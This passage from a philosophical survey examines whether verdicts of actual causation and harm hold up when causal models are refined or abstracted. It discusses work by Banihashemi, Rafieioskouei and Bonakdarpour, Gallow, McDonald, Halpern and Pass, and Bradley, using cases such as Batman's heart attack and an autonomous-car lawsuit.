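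Suppose the light keeps a patient awake. In the model with only the dials, Ann's setting does no harm, because the other two dials agree whatever she does and the lamp stays on. Each of the other two people could have turned the lamp off by choosing 0. The second model adds a variable for each dial value, equal to 1 if nobody uses that value and 0 otherwise. Ann's dial is set to 1, so the variable for that value is 0. If we hold that variable at 0 and move Ann's dial to 0, no value counts as unused and the lamp goes off, so in this model Ann's setting harmed the patient.

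Gössler and colleagues conclude that the analysis should depend on what a model means and not on its syntax, since otherwise no theory of equivalence between models is possible. That requirement is reasonable, but the two models don't mean quite the same thing. They give the same results for every setting of the dials, but the second also predicts what happens when someone sets one of its extra variables. As with K in Batman's case, the witness against Ann counts only if someone could set these variables separately. If they stand for detectors wired to the lamp, an engineer could do so, and the second model contains a fact about the wiring that the first omits. The first model also isn't a constructive abstraction of the second, because it drops variables that affect the lamp.

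### Abstract actions and the programs that carry them out

Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski proved versions of both properties for a different definition of causation in *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes* (2022). They use the situation calculus, a logic that describes the world through sequences of actions. If an effect holds at the end of a sequence, its main cause is the action that last made it true. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made it possible for the main cause to happen or to have that effect.

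Their example is a rescue robot that updates its software, drives to the site of an emergency and removes rubble. Removing the rubble is the main cause of the site being clear. Driving there is an indirect cause, because the robot had to be at the site to remove the rubble. The software update is not a cause.

A high-level theory may contain a single action, "rescue", that the robot can carry out by either removing rubble or evacuating people. A *refinement mapping* translates each high-level action into a low-level program that implements it, and each high-level fact into a low-level condition. A low-level model matches a high-level one if, under this mapping, the same high-level actions are possible in both and lead to the same high-level facts. The high-level theory is a *sound* abstraction if every low-level model has a matching high-level one, and *complete* if every high-level model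 has a matching low-level one.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that under a sound abstraction, if an abstract action is the main cause of an abstract effect, then the program that implements it is the only main cause of the corresponding low-level effect. Under a complete abstraction, the main cause carries over from the low level to the abstract level in the same way. For indirect causes, their theorems also require that the low-level theory specify the initial state completely, and that the later action the indirect cause made possible already be a cause at both levels. They sketch the proofs.

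The downward theorems need two further assumptions. Everything that happens at the low level must be part of carrying out some high-level action, and effects must not switch back and forth while a high-level action is under way. To see why the second is needed, suppose a guard locks a prisoner in his cell. At the change of shift, a second guard unlocks the door, looks in and locks it again. (This is an invented version of the paper's abstract example.) If the high-level model treats the shift change as a single action, the prisoner is locked in before and after it, and the first guard's action is the cause. In the detailed model, the second guard's action is the cause, because he was the last to lock the door.

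Sound abstraction also implies that every way of carrying out a sequence of abstract actions has the same effects on the abstract facts. This corresponds to the invariance condition that total cholesterol failed. The robot example meets this condition because the abstract fact is only that the robot "aided in rescue". A person trapped inside the building may care whether it evacuated people or moved rubble, but the theorem doesn't cover that difference because the high-level theory cannot express it.

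These theorems are stronger than any available for H2, since they include preservation upwards. They avoid the difficulties of H2 because this kind of cause involves no contrast with an alternative and holds nothing fixed. The heart attack counts as the cause of Batman's death because he died then and stayed dead. But harm also requires a comparison with how well off the person would have been, which the theorems don't cover, so the drowning soldier's officer could still be either cleared or blamed.

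### Searching a small model for causes in a large one

Software engineers have a practical reason to want verdicts to carry over correctly from a simpler model, because searching for causes in a large model takes a long time. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, search recorded runs of a machine for the decision that caused a failure. Their method approximates the record in two ways because the older definitions of cause have two kinds of requirement.

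AC1 and AC2(a) require only that there is one run in which the suspected decision precedes the failure and another in which neither occurs. A small sample of runs can show this, because every run in the sample is also in the full record. If the sample contains no such runs, the algorithm adds more. AC2(b) must hold for every relevant run, so a sample can't establish it. The algorithm therefore checks it in a model that merges similar states and may include runs that never happened. If the condition holds even there, it should hold in the full record. If it fails, the algorithm removes some of the invented states and tries again.

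They state a soundness theorem, according to which any cause the algorithm reports is a cause in the full record. They don't claim completeness, and the search may never end. The theorem also has several limits:

- It assumes that merging states never hides a difference in the variables on the causal path. In their programs, states that lead to different outcomes stay separate.
- The algorithm skips AC3, which they consider less important, so a reported cause may have irrelevant parts.
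- The AC2(b) they print has the 2001 wording, which blames the person who loaded a gun that was never fired.

The printed proof also has a gap, so it does not establish the theorem, though the theorem may well be true. A proof by contradiction should start from a run that meets the conditions of AC2(b) but does not end in failure. This one starts from a run that breaks those conditions and ends in failure, which would not contradict AC2(b). A repair looks possible, since a real counterexample ought to remain one after merging. But this requires that merging not erase the differences between a run and the actual one in the variables W, and the stated assumption concerns only the variables on the causal path.

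The tests used a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley and a simulated lunar lander, both steered by neural networks, and a simulated F-16 autopilot. On the lander, the method processed up to 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds, while a general-purpose logic solver working on the full record exceeded the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs. The causes the method found are plausible. One car failed because it first accelerated towards the goal when it needed to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. One F-16 climbed so steeply that the autopilot's correction pushed its angle of attack to −17, below the limit of −15. But these are worked examples, and the paper has no independent list of true causes to compare them with.

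*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) extends the method to machines that behave randomly. It follows the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition, which requires the failure to be more probable in the actual world than in comparable worlds without the cause. Under a requirement like this, the neighbour's sneeze would not count as a cause.

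An abstract state may merge several detailed ones with different chances of failure, so the merged model gives a range of probabilities. The algorithm accepts a cause only if the lowest probability with the cause exceeds the highest probability without it. This cautious test resembles the rule that a claim about cholesterol is definite only if it has the same truth value for every realiser.

In the worked example, a merged state of the car fails the test because the probability of failure through that state is at least 0.1, while the probability by other routes could be as high as 0.15. After the algorithm splits the state into three, one part passes, with 0.345 against 0.15, so the coarse model missed a cause. The algorithm treats a negative result only as a reason to refine the model, never as a finding that nothing caused the failure. A claimant could ask a court to treat a coarse finding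 of no harm under H2 the same way.

The example also shows a problem with the test, which compares the chance of failing through a state with the chance of failing without passing through it. Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of runs and is always fatal, while 2% of runs end in death for other reasons. (This example is not from a published source.) The fault fails the test because 1% is less than 2%, even though it killed everyone it affected. Judging harm to a particular victim requires a comparison that assumes the fault has occurred.

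Rafieioskouei and colleagues again state that any cause the algorithm finds in the abstract model is a cause in the original. In the largest model of the first F-16 scenario, with 13,842 states, the search took about 396 seconds with abstraction, using the faster of two refinement strategies, and 9,582 seconds without it. Abstraction could be slower for small models, as with a lander model of 192 states that took 0.20 seconds with it and 0.09 seconds without.

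### Verdicts by kind of refinement

The table shows the results for a single event. "Harm" means that a coarse verdict of harm survives the refinement, "no harm" means that a coarse verdict of no harm survives, "both" means that both verdicts survive, and "neither" means that neither does. H2 uses the 2015 definition of cause, and the last column uses the basic formula of Richens and colleagues, with the same default action at both levels.

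| What the finer model adds | Comparative account | H1 and H2 | Harm against the default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, in a conservative extension | Both: nothing is held fixed, and the old relations stay the same. | Harm: old witnesses still work, but a new variable may supply another. | Both: the default action leads to the same outcome as before. |
| Alternatives to the event | Harm: an alternative that was better remains better. | Harm: the old contrast remains, but a new one may reveal harm. | Both: only the action taken and the default action matter. |
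| Parts of the action and other variables, with the coarse model a constructive abstraction | Both: every realiser of the contrast gives the same utility. | Harm: some part of the action inherits it, but a partial witness may reveal more. | Both: every realiser of the default action gives the same loss. |
| Realisers with different effects | Neither: the answer depends on which realiser replaces the actual one. | Neither: a witness does not settle which realiser to use. | Neither: the amount depends on how the modeller chooses or weights the realisers. |
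| Members of a population | Harm: if the average falls, someone is worse off. | Harm, if the default is the best outcome, because whoever lost is then below it. | Harm: one person's gain no longer hides another's loss. |
| Finer outcomes with the old utilities | Both: the account compares only utilities. | Both, if nobody can hold parts of the outcome fixed separately. | Both: the formula uses only utilities. |
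| Finer outcomes with new utilities | Neither: a loss may appear or disappear. | Neither: the outcome may also cross the default. | Neither: the amount follows the new utilities. |
| Exceptions to a coarse law whose worst error is α | Both, for differences in utility above 2α, which the error cannot reverse. | Harm, if the loss exceeds 2α, the outcome is more than α below the default and the error bound covers the witness. | Harm, if the amount exceeds 2α, which is the most it can be wrong by. |

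## Whether a verdict of harm should depend on the model

Under every definition in the table, some kinds of added detail can overturn a verdict of harm or leave it unsettled. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault, and if so whether it lies in the definitions, in the coarse models or in the notion of harm itself.

Two disputes will help to compare their positions. Suppose that a faulty drug caused Batman's heart attack and his heirs sue the drug's maker. The maker uses the model with only the heart attack H, the cannonball C and the death D. The heirs use the one that adds K, which is 1 if the cannonball hits Batman while he is alive. As before, the heart attack alone harmed him under H1 and H2 only if the model includes K. The other dispute is the one between Bob and the manufacturer of his autonomous car over whether an alert belongs among the car's options. (The lawsuit is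 invented, and no published source applies the positions below to either dispute unless the text says so.)

### Stating the choices openly

Beckers and colleagues accept that verdicts of harm depend on the model. Their best argument is that a vague disagreement about harm becomes narrower once both sides write down their models. For example, they treat the dispute over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising her as a disagreement about the default utility. Similarly, Batman's heirs and the drug's maker find that they disagree only about whether to represent a fact that a pathologist can establish, namely that the cannonball hit a dead man.

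The obvious objection is that a party can get any verdict it likes by choosing a suitable model. Halpern and Hitchcock, in their article on the art of modelling, agree that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but they offer rules of thumb for criticising a choice:

- Different variables should be logically independent. A model should not have one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says hello loudly, because nobody could make her do the second without the first.
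- The values of a variable should be possibilities that the modeller takes seriously.
- The model should have enough variables to represent the structure of the situation. If an accurate addition overturns its verdict, it probably had too few.

The rule about independence excludes carelessly chosen variables, but the heirs can satisfy it and keep their verdict. If K meant "the cannonball kills Batman", then K = 1 and D = 0 would be a contradiction. "The cannonball hits him while he is alive" avoids this, since a man can survive a hit. But K = 1 would still imply that the cannonball hit him, so C has to stand for the firing of the cannon instead. With that change the heirs' model satisfies the rule. It also becomes more plausible, because holding K at 0 now requires only that the cannon fires and misses.

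The rule about having enough variables also favours the heirs. Under the 2015 definition of cause, adding an accurate variable can never overturn a finding that a single event did harm, while a finding of no harm is always open to revision. (Under the 2005 definition, Halpern's alternation theorem implies that some verdicts would never satisfy the rule.) The rules help Bob much less. He considers the alert a serious possibility and the manufacturer does not, so the rule about serious possibilities only restates their dispute. The objection is therefore too strong where the parties disagree about variables, because the facts limit which variables they can add, but it is close to right where they disagree about options or defaults.

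### Removing detail that does not matter

In *A model-invariant theory of causation*, Gallow (2021) wants a theory whose verdicts stay the same when a modeller removes variables that do not matter. He develops the idea at length in an earlier draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018). Many correct models contain any given cause and effect, and nobody wants to check them all. If one correct model were enough to establish causation, proving it would be easy, but disproving it would require checking every correct model. That rule would suit Batman's heirs, while the drug's maker would prefer that every correct model had to imply causation. Gallow instead proposes *Model Invariance*, the principle that if two correct models both contain the cause and the effect, either both imply that one caused the other or neither does.

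He proposes two principles for telling when a smaller model is still correct. In his models, the variables at the start of a causal chain, such as H and C, are themselves the background variables.

- *Exogenous Reduction*: to remove a background variable, replace it with its actual value in every equation. The variable is *inessential* if each remaining equation can still produce every value of the variable it governs. Removing an inessential background variable from a correct model leaves a correct model.
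- *Endogenous Reduction*: to remove any other variable, replace it with the right-hand side of its own equation. It is inessential if it depends on just one variable, directly influences at most one, and is the only direct link between them, and if the remaining equations can still produce all their values. Removing it also leaves a correct model.

A match lights if someone strikes it and there is oxygen. If there is oxygen, we can remove that variable and write that the match lights if struck. If there is none, we can't remove it, because we would be left with an equation on which the match never lights.

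These principles do not turn the heirs' model into the maker's, because K depends on both H and C and so is not inessential. Gallow rejects a model of the same form as the maker's because it represents the two threats in the same way and implies that they lead to the outcome by separate routes, when in fact one blocks the other. So on his view the maker's model is incorrect, although everything it implies about interventions on H, C and D is true.

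The 2015 definition still fails his test. Add S, which is 1 if Batman's heart stops, and write

S = H,
K = (not H) and C,
D = S or K.

As before, holding K at 0 makes the heart attack an actual cause of the death. Now take the cannonball for granted by replacing C with 1. K's equation becomes K = not H, and every equation can still give 0 or 1, so C was inessential. K now depends only on H and influences only D, and H influences D only through S and K. So K is inessential too, and removing it leaves

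S = H,
D = S or (not H).

The last equation is true as long as the cannonball is on its way, though it looks odd. Setting H to 0 now leaves Batman dead whether or not we hold S at 1, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. The heart attack is no longer an actual cause, so under H2 it no longer counts as harming him. Gallow gives the same equations for a network of neurons, and says that the theories of Hitchcock, Woodward, and Halpern and Pearl also give different verdicts when someone removes inessential variables.

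In his own theory, he examines one equation at a time. In the smaller model, he changes S from 1 to 0 in D's equation while keeping H at its actual value of 1. The equation then gives D = 0, so the death depends *locally* on the stopping of the heart, which depends on the heart attack. Roughly, a chain of such links makes the heart attack a cause. The same chain exists in the larger model, so the verdict no longer depends on whether K is included.

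Under this rule, some things would also count as causes when they are not. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and survives. He survives if he jumps or if no boulder falls, and he jumps if a boulder falls. These are the equations of the smaller Batman model, with the boulder in place of the heart attack and survival in place of death. But hardly anyone thinks the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Gallow therefore sorts each variable's values into *default* ones, which persist if nothing interferes, and *deviant* ones, which depart from them. (These defaults are separate from the default utility and the default action.) A causal path must have deviant values at its start, at its end, and wherever another active route branches off or rejoins. Local dependence is enough for a link between two deviant values, but a link that involves a default value has to pass the but-for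 test. Death is deviant and survival is not, so the heart attack caused Batman's death and the boulder did not cause the hiker's survival.

### What invariance costs

The new distinction between default and deviant can separate the heart attack from the officer who did not try to save the drowning soldier, two cases that H2 has to treat alike because they have the same equations. If making no attempt is a default, the but-for test applies, and the officer counts as harmless because the soldier would have died anyway. If neglecting a duty is deviant, the officer caused the death. Gallow suggests treating a broken promise as deviant, so that a neighbour who promised to water a plant and didn't caused its death, while a neighbour who promised nothing did not. People could disagree about what is deviant as easily as about which variables to include. Gallow offers no general account of how to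 decide, and grants that a theory like his is incomplete without one.

The theory also has trouble with cases in which people are deprived of something they have not yet received. Suppose a thief takes a parcel of medicine from a delivery van, a rival would have taken it a minute later, and the patient goes without. (The example is invented, but it has the structure of a case Gallow discusses.) If not having the parcel is the patient's default state, the theory implies that the thief did not cause her to go without it, since she would have gone without it anyway. If he had taken the medicine from her shelf, he would have caused its loss. Gallow suggests avoiding this result by treating the parcel's arrival as the default once someone has sent it. But this again makes the verdict depend on a classification that his theory does not supply.

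He also leaves open whether plain but-for dependence counts as causation when a default value is involved. The theory is invariant either way, but the choice matters for harm, because if such dependence does not count, a person can harm a patient by an omission only if the omission is deviant.

Gallow defends invariance by arguing that people use causation to assign blame, and that blame should not change when someone discovers an intermediate step. If pulling a trigger turns out to fire the gun by removing something that was preventing it from firing, this should not change who killed the victim. The argument is persuasive for steps that add only mechanism, but his principles cover no other variables. They decide the lawsuit for Batman's heirs, assuming that death is deviant, but they do not help Bob, because they do not deal with removing one of a variable's possible values.

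Invariance also depends on agreement about what makes a model correct. In *A Theory of Structural Determination*, Gallow argues that the usual view, on which a model is correct if the right counterfactuals are true, has difficulty ensuring that someone could change each relation in the model separately. He offers another account meant to guarantee this.

### Claims that nobody has to withdraw

Gallow's later theory, in *How to Trace a Causal Process* (2022), aims for something weaker. A modeller who adds variables never has to retract the theory's claims that one event caused another. An investigator starts from an event and works forward through the equations in order. At each variable, she changes all the included earlier values that feed into it, leaves the others alone, and checks whether the variable changes. She must include every deviant consequence, but may leave out default ones.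 If she includes a default consequence, she has to follow everything that comes after it until the branches rejoin.

For example, a tornado approaches a farm and destroys the house, but Aunt Em runs to the storm cellar and survives. If the investigator followed only the path through the cellar, she would conclude that the tornado saved Aunt Em. But the destruction of the house is deviant, so the investigator must include it. Aunt Em would still have survived if the house had been intact and she had been outside the cellar, so the tornado did not cause her survival. In Batman's case, it is a default that the cannonball did not hit a living man, so the investigator can leave this out. She then finds that the heart attack caused his death.

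However, the theory guarantees only that claims of causation survive when variables are added. In the small model with H, S and D = S or (not H), D depends directly on both H and S, so the investigator must change both. D is then still 1, and the heart attack does not count as a cause until someone adds K. (This calculation is not from a published source.) If both models are correct, as Gallow's earlier principles imply, the later theory is not invariant. As with the 2015 definition applied to single events, adding variables can establish a cause but not remove one. Batman's heirs could therefore keep their verdict in a more detailed model, but a verdict for the drug's maker would always be open to reversal.

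The later theory does better on some other cases. In one, two players, Fozzie and Harry, each have a switch. They win $1,000,000 if the switches end up aligned, and otherwise the money burns. The switches start misaligned. Fozzie flips his to win the money, and then Harry, who wants to see the explosion, flips his too. If Fozzie had done nothing, Harry would have done nothing either, and the money would still have burned. Under H1 and H2, with a default utility of winning, Fozzie strictly harmed himself, because they win if we hold Harry's flip fixed and undo Fozzie's. Fozzie's flip also counts as a cause of the loss under Gallow's earlier theory. Under the later theory it does not, because Harry's flip is a deviant consequence of Fozzie's and the investigator has to include it.

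### Causation relative to background possibilities

McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, observes that most theories conclude that one event caused another if some *apt* model implies it. She thinks that nobody has a complete account of which models are apt, but that everyone agrees an apt model must at least be accurate. She defines accuracy by three conditions:

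- The modeller's interpretation of the variables is permissible. The values of each variable exclude one another and cover all the alternatives, and the values of different variables have no logical, conceptual or part-whole connections.
- The starting values match what really happened.
- All the counterfactuals that follow from the equations are true.

McDonald then argues that whether a model meets these conditions can depend on which background possibilities we consider. She calls a set of such possibilities a *modal profile*. Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. A simple model has one variable for whether the chip is red and another for whether Alice pecks, and it implies that if the chip were red, she would peck. This is true if we hold fixed what the factory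 makes, since any red chip in the yard would be scarlet, but false if the chip could have been any colour.

The choice of modal profile can produce strange causes. The Prince of Wales promises to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. Suppose the greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:20, the palace serves biscuits only during those same minutes, and the fastest runner needs 20 minutes to get from one room to the other. Eating biscuits and watering the plant then exclude each other, so a model can make them the two values of one variable. In that model, eating biscuits caused the plant's death. If a single accurate model is enough to establish causation, eating biscuits caused the death without qualification. That sounds wrong, because in a wider sense the Prince could have done both. McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a modal profile,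 so eating biscuits caused the death given the greenhouse's hours and the layout of the palace, but not given everything that is possible.

Her view fits Bob's case well. The manufacturer's two options cover all the alternatives if we hold the car's programming fixed, but they leave one out if we don't. Each side's model is accurate relative to its own background, so the car strictly harmed Bob relative to one background but not the other. Similarly, whether a rise in total cholesterol harmed a patient depended on whether her HDL could have fallen below 50.

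A court deciding whether to order compensation needs more than this. McDonald replies that although people choose which profile to consider, they do not choose what causes what within it. She also prefers some profiles to others, because a causal claim is more useful if it holds in ordinary circumstances and doesn't require anyone to keep track of odd facts such as a greenhouse's opening hours. This favours Bob somewhat, since the car's programming is a peculiar fact that the manufacturer could have changed. But holding fewer facts fixed usually adds alternatives, so a general preference for broad profiles would bring back the problem of the passers-by with ropes.

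The view does not settle the dispute between Batman's heirs and the drug's maker. Both models can meet McDonald's conditions relative to the same profile, because the maker's equation gives the right answer for every setting of H and C. Their verdicts differ only because the heirs' model has one more variable to hold fixed. If one apt model is enough, the heirs win. Rejecting the maker's model would require a stricter test, such as Gallow's requirement that a correct model also represent the causal routes correctly.

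### Leaving out the causal model

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Rafael Pass define causation for any framework that specifies when counterfactuals are true, such as Lewis's, which ranks possible worlds by similarity. A is a cause of B if both happened and, for some true statement from a chosen list, B would not have happened if A had not happened and that statement had still been true. The definition also includes a minimality condition like AC3.

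The list of statements plays the same role as the variables in a witness, and verdicts depend on it in the same way. If the list contains only statements about the values of variables, joined by "and", the definition agrees with Halpern's 2015 definition in ordinary causal models. If it also contains statements joined by "or", other events become causes. For example, the statement "either Batman's heart did not stop or the cannonball did not kill him" is true because the cannonball did not kill him. If the cannon had not fired, the statement could also have been true because his heart did not stop, and then he would have lived. The cannonball therefore counts as a cause of Batman's death, even though he was already dead. Halpern and Pass make this point about Billy's rock, and add that unrestricted "or" statements would make everything a cause.

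Halpern and Pass also use the definition to examine which alternatives should count. A man is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because entering the right code was one of his alternatives. If worlds are ranked by similarity and the list has no "or" statements, running away is a cause only if he would have entered the right code had he stayed. They find this more reasonable, but think the 2015 definition is arguably right if the code has only one digit.

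Bob and the manufacturer could use this approach to ask what the car would most likely have done instead of steering into the fence, which is narrower than asking whether any better option existed. But they would still have to agree on which situations are most similar to the actual one, and the manufacturer would reply that the car has the same programming in those situations.

### Is harm a jumble?

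Bradley would tell both pairs of litigants to stop asking about harm. In the passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he says that the counterexamples to the comparative account "seem fatal" and that no alternative has gained any acceptance. He regards two problems as especially serious: preemption, as in Batman's case, and how to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit her. Verdicts that change with the model's level of detail might seem to further support his view.

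In many cases, a verdict of harm changes with the model because the coarse question was underspecified, not because harm is a confused notion. The maker's model left out a fact about the order of events, and the claim about total cholesterol left out how the total would have been divided. Distance is not a confused notion either, though "How far is it to the station?" has no answer until someone names a starting point. The question about harm got an answer once someone supplied the missing fact or contrast.

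Other disagreements, such as those over Betty's default or whether to treat the officer like the heart attack, persist when both parties know all the facts. These cases support Bradley. In ordinary use, "harm" seems to combine at least three ideas: bringing about a bad state, making someone worse off than she would have been, and depriving her of something she could expect.

It is less clear that a replacement would work better. Suppose the legal test were only whether a person was worse off than she would have been. Adding variables to the model would not change the answer, but the answer would still depend on the list of alternatives in Bob's case and on how cholesterol is split in the patient's. Any notion that compares what happened with what would have happened has these problems. A notion without such a comparison, such as how badly off someone is, would avoid them but would not distinguish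 a victim from someone who had always been in poor health.

Bradley's advice works best in the lawsuit over the drug. Both sides can accept that the heart attack killed Batman and that he would have died a millisecond later without it. They can then argue, without using the word "harm", about how much the maker should pay for a death that was about to happen anyway.

The strongest reply is that laws already use the word "harm". Beckers and colleagues count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, and quote the European Commission's remark that stakeholders wanted a definition. A judge applying such a law cannot decline to say whether there was harm. Legislators could still follow Bradley by stating in each law what to compare the outcome with, what to hold fixed and what baseline to use. Beckers and colleagues ask modellers to make much the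 same choices explicit, so they now differ from him mainly on whether to call the result "harm".
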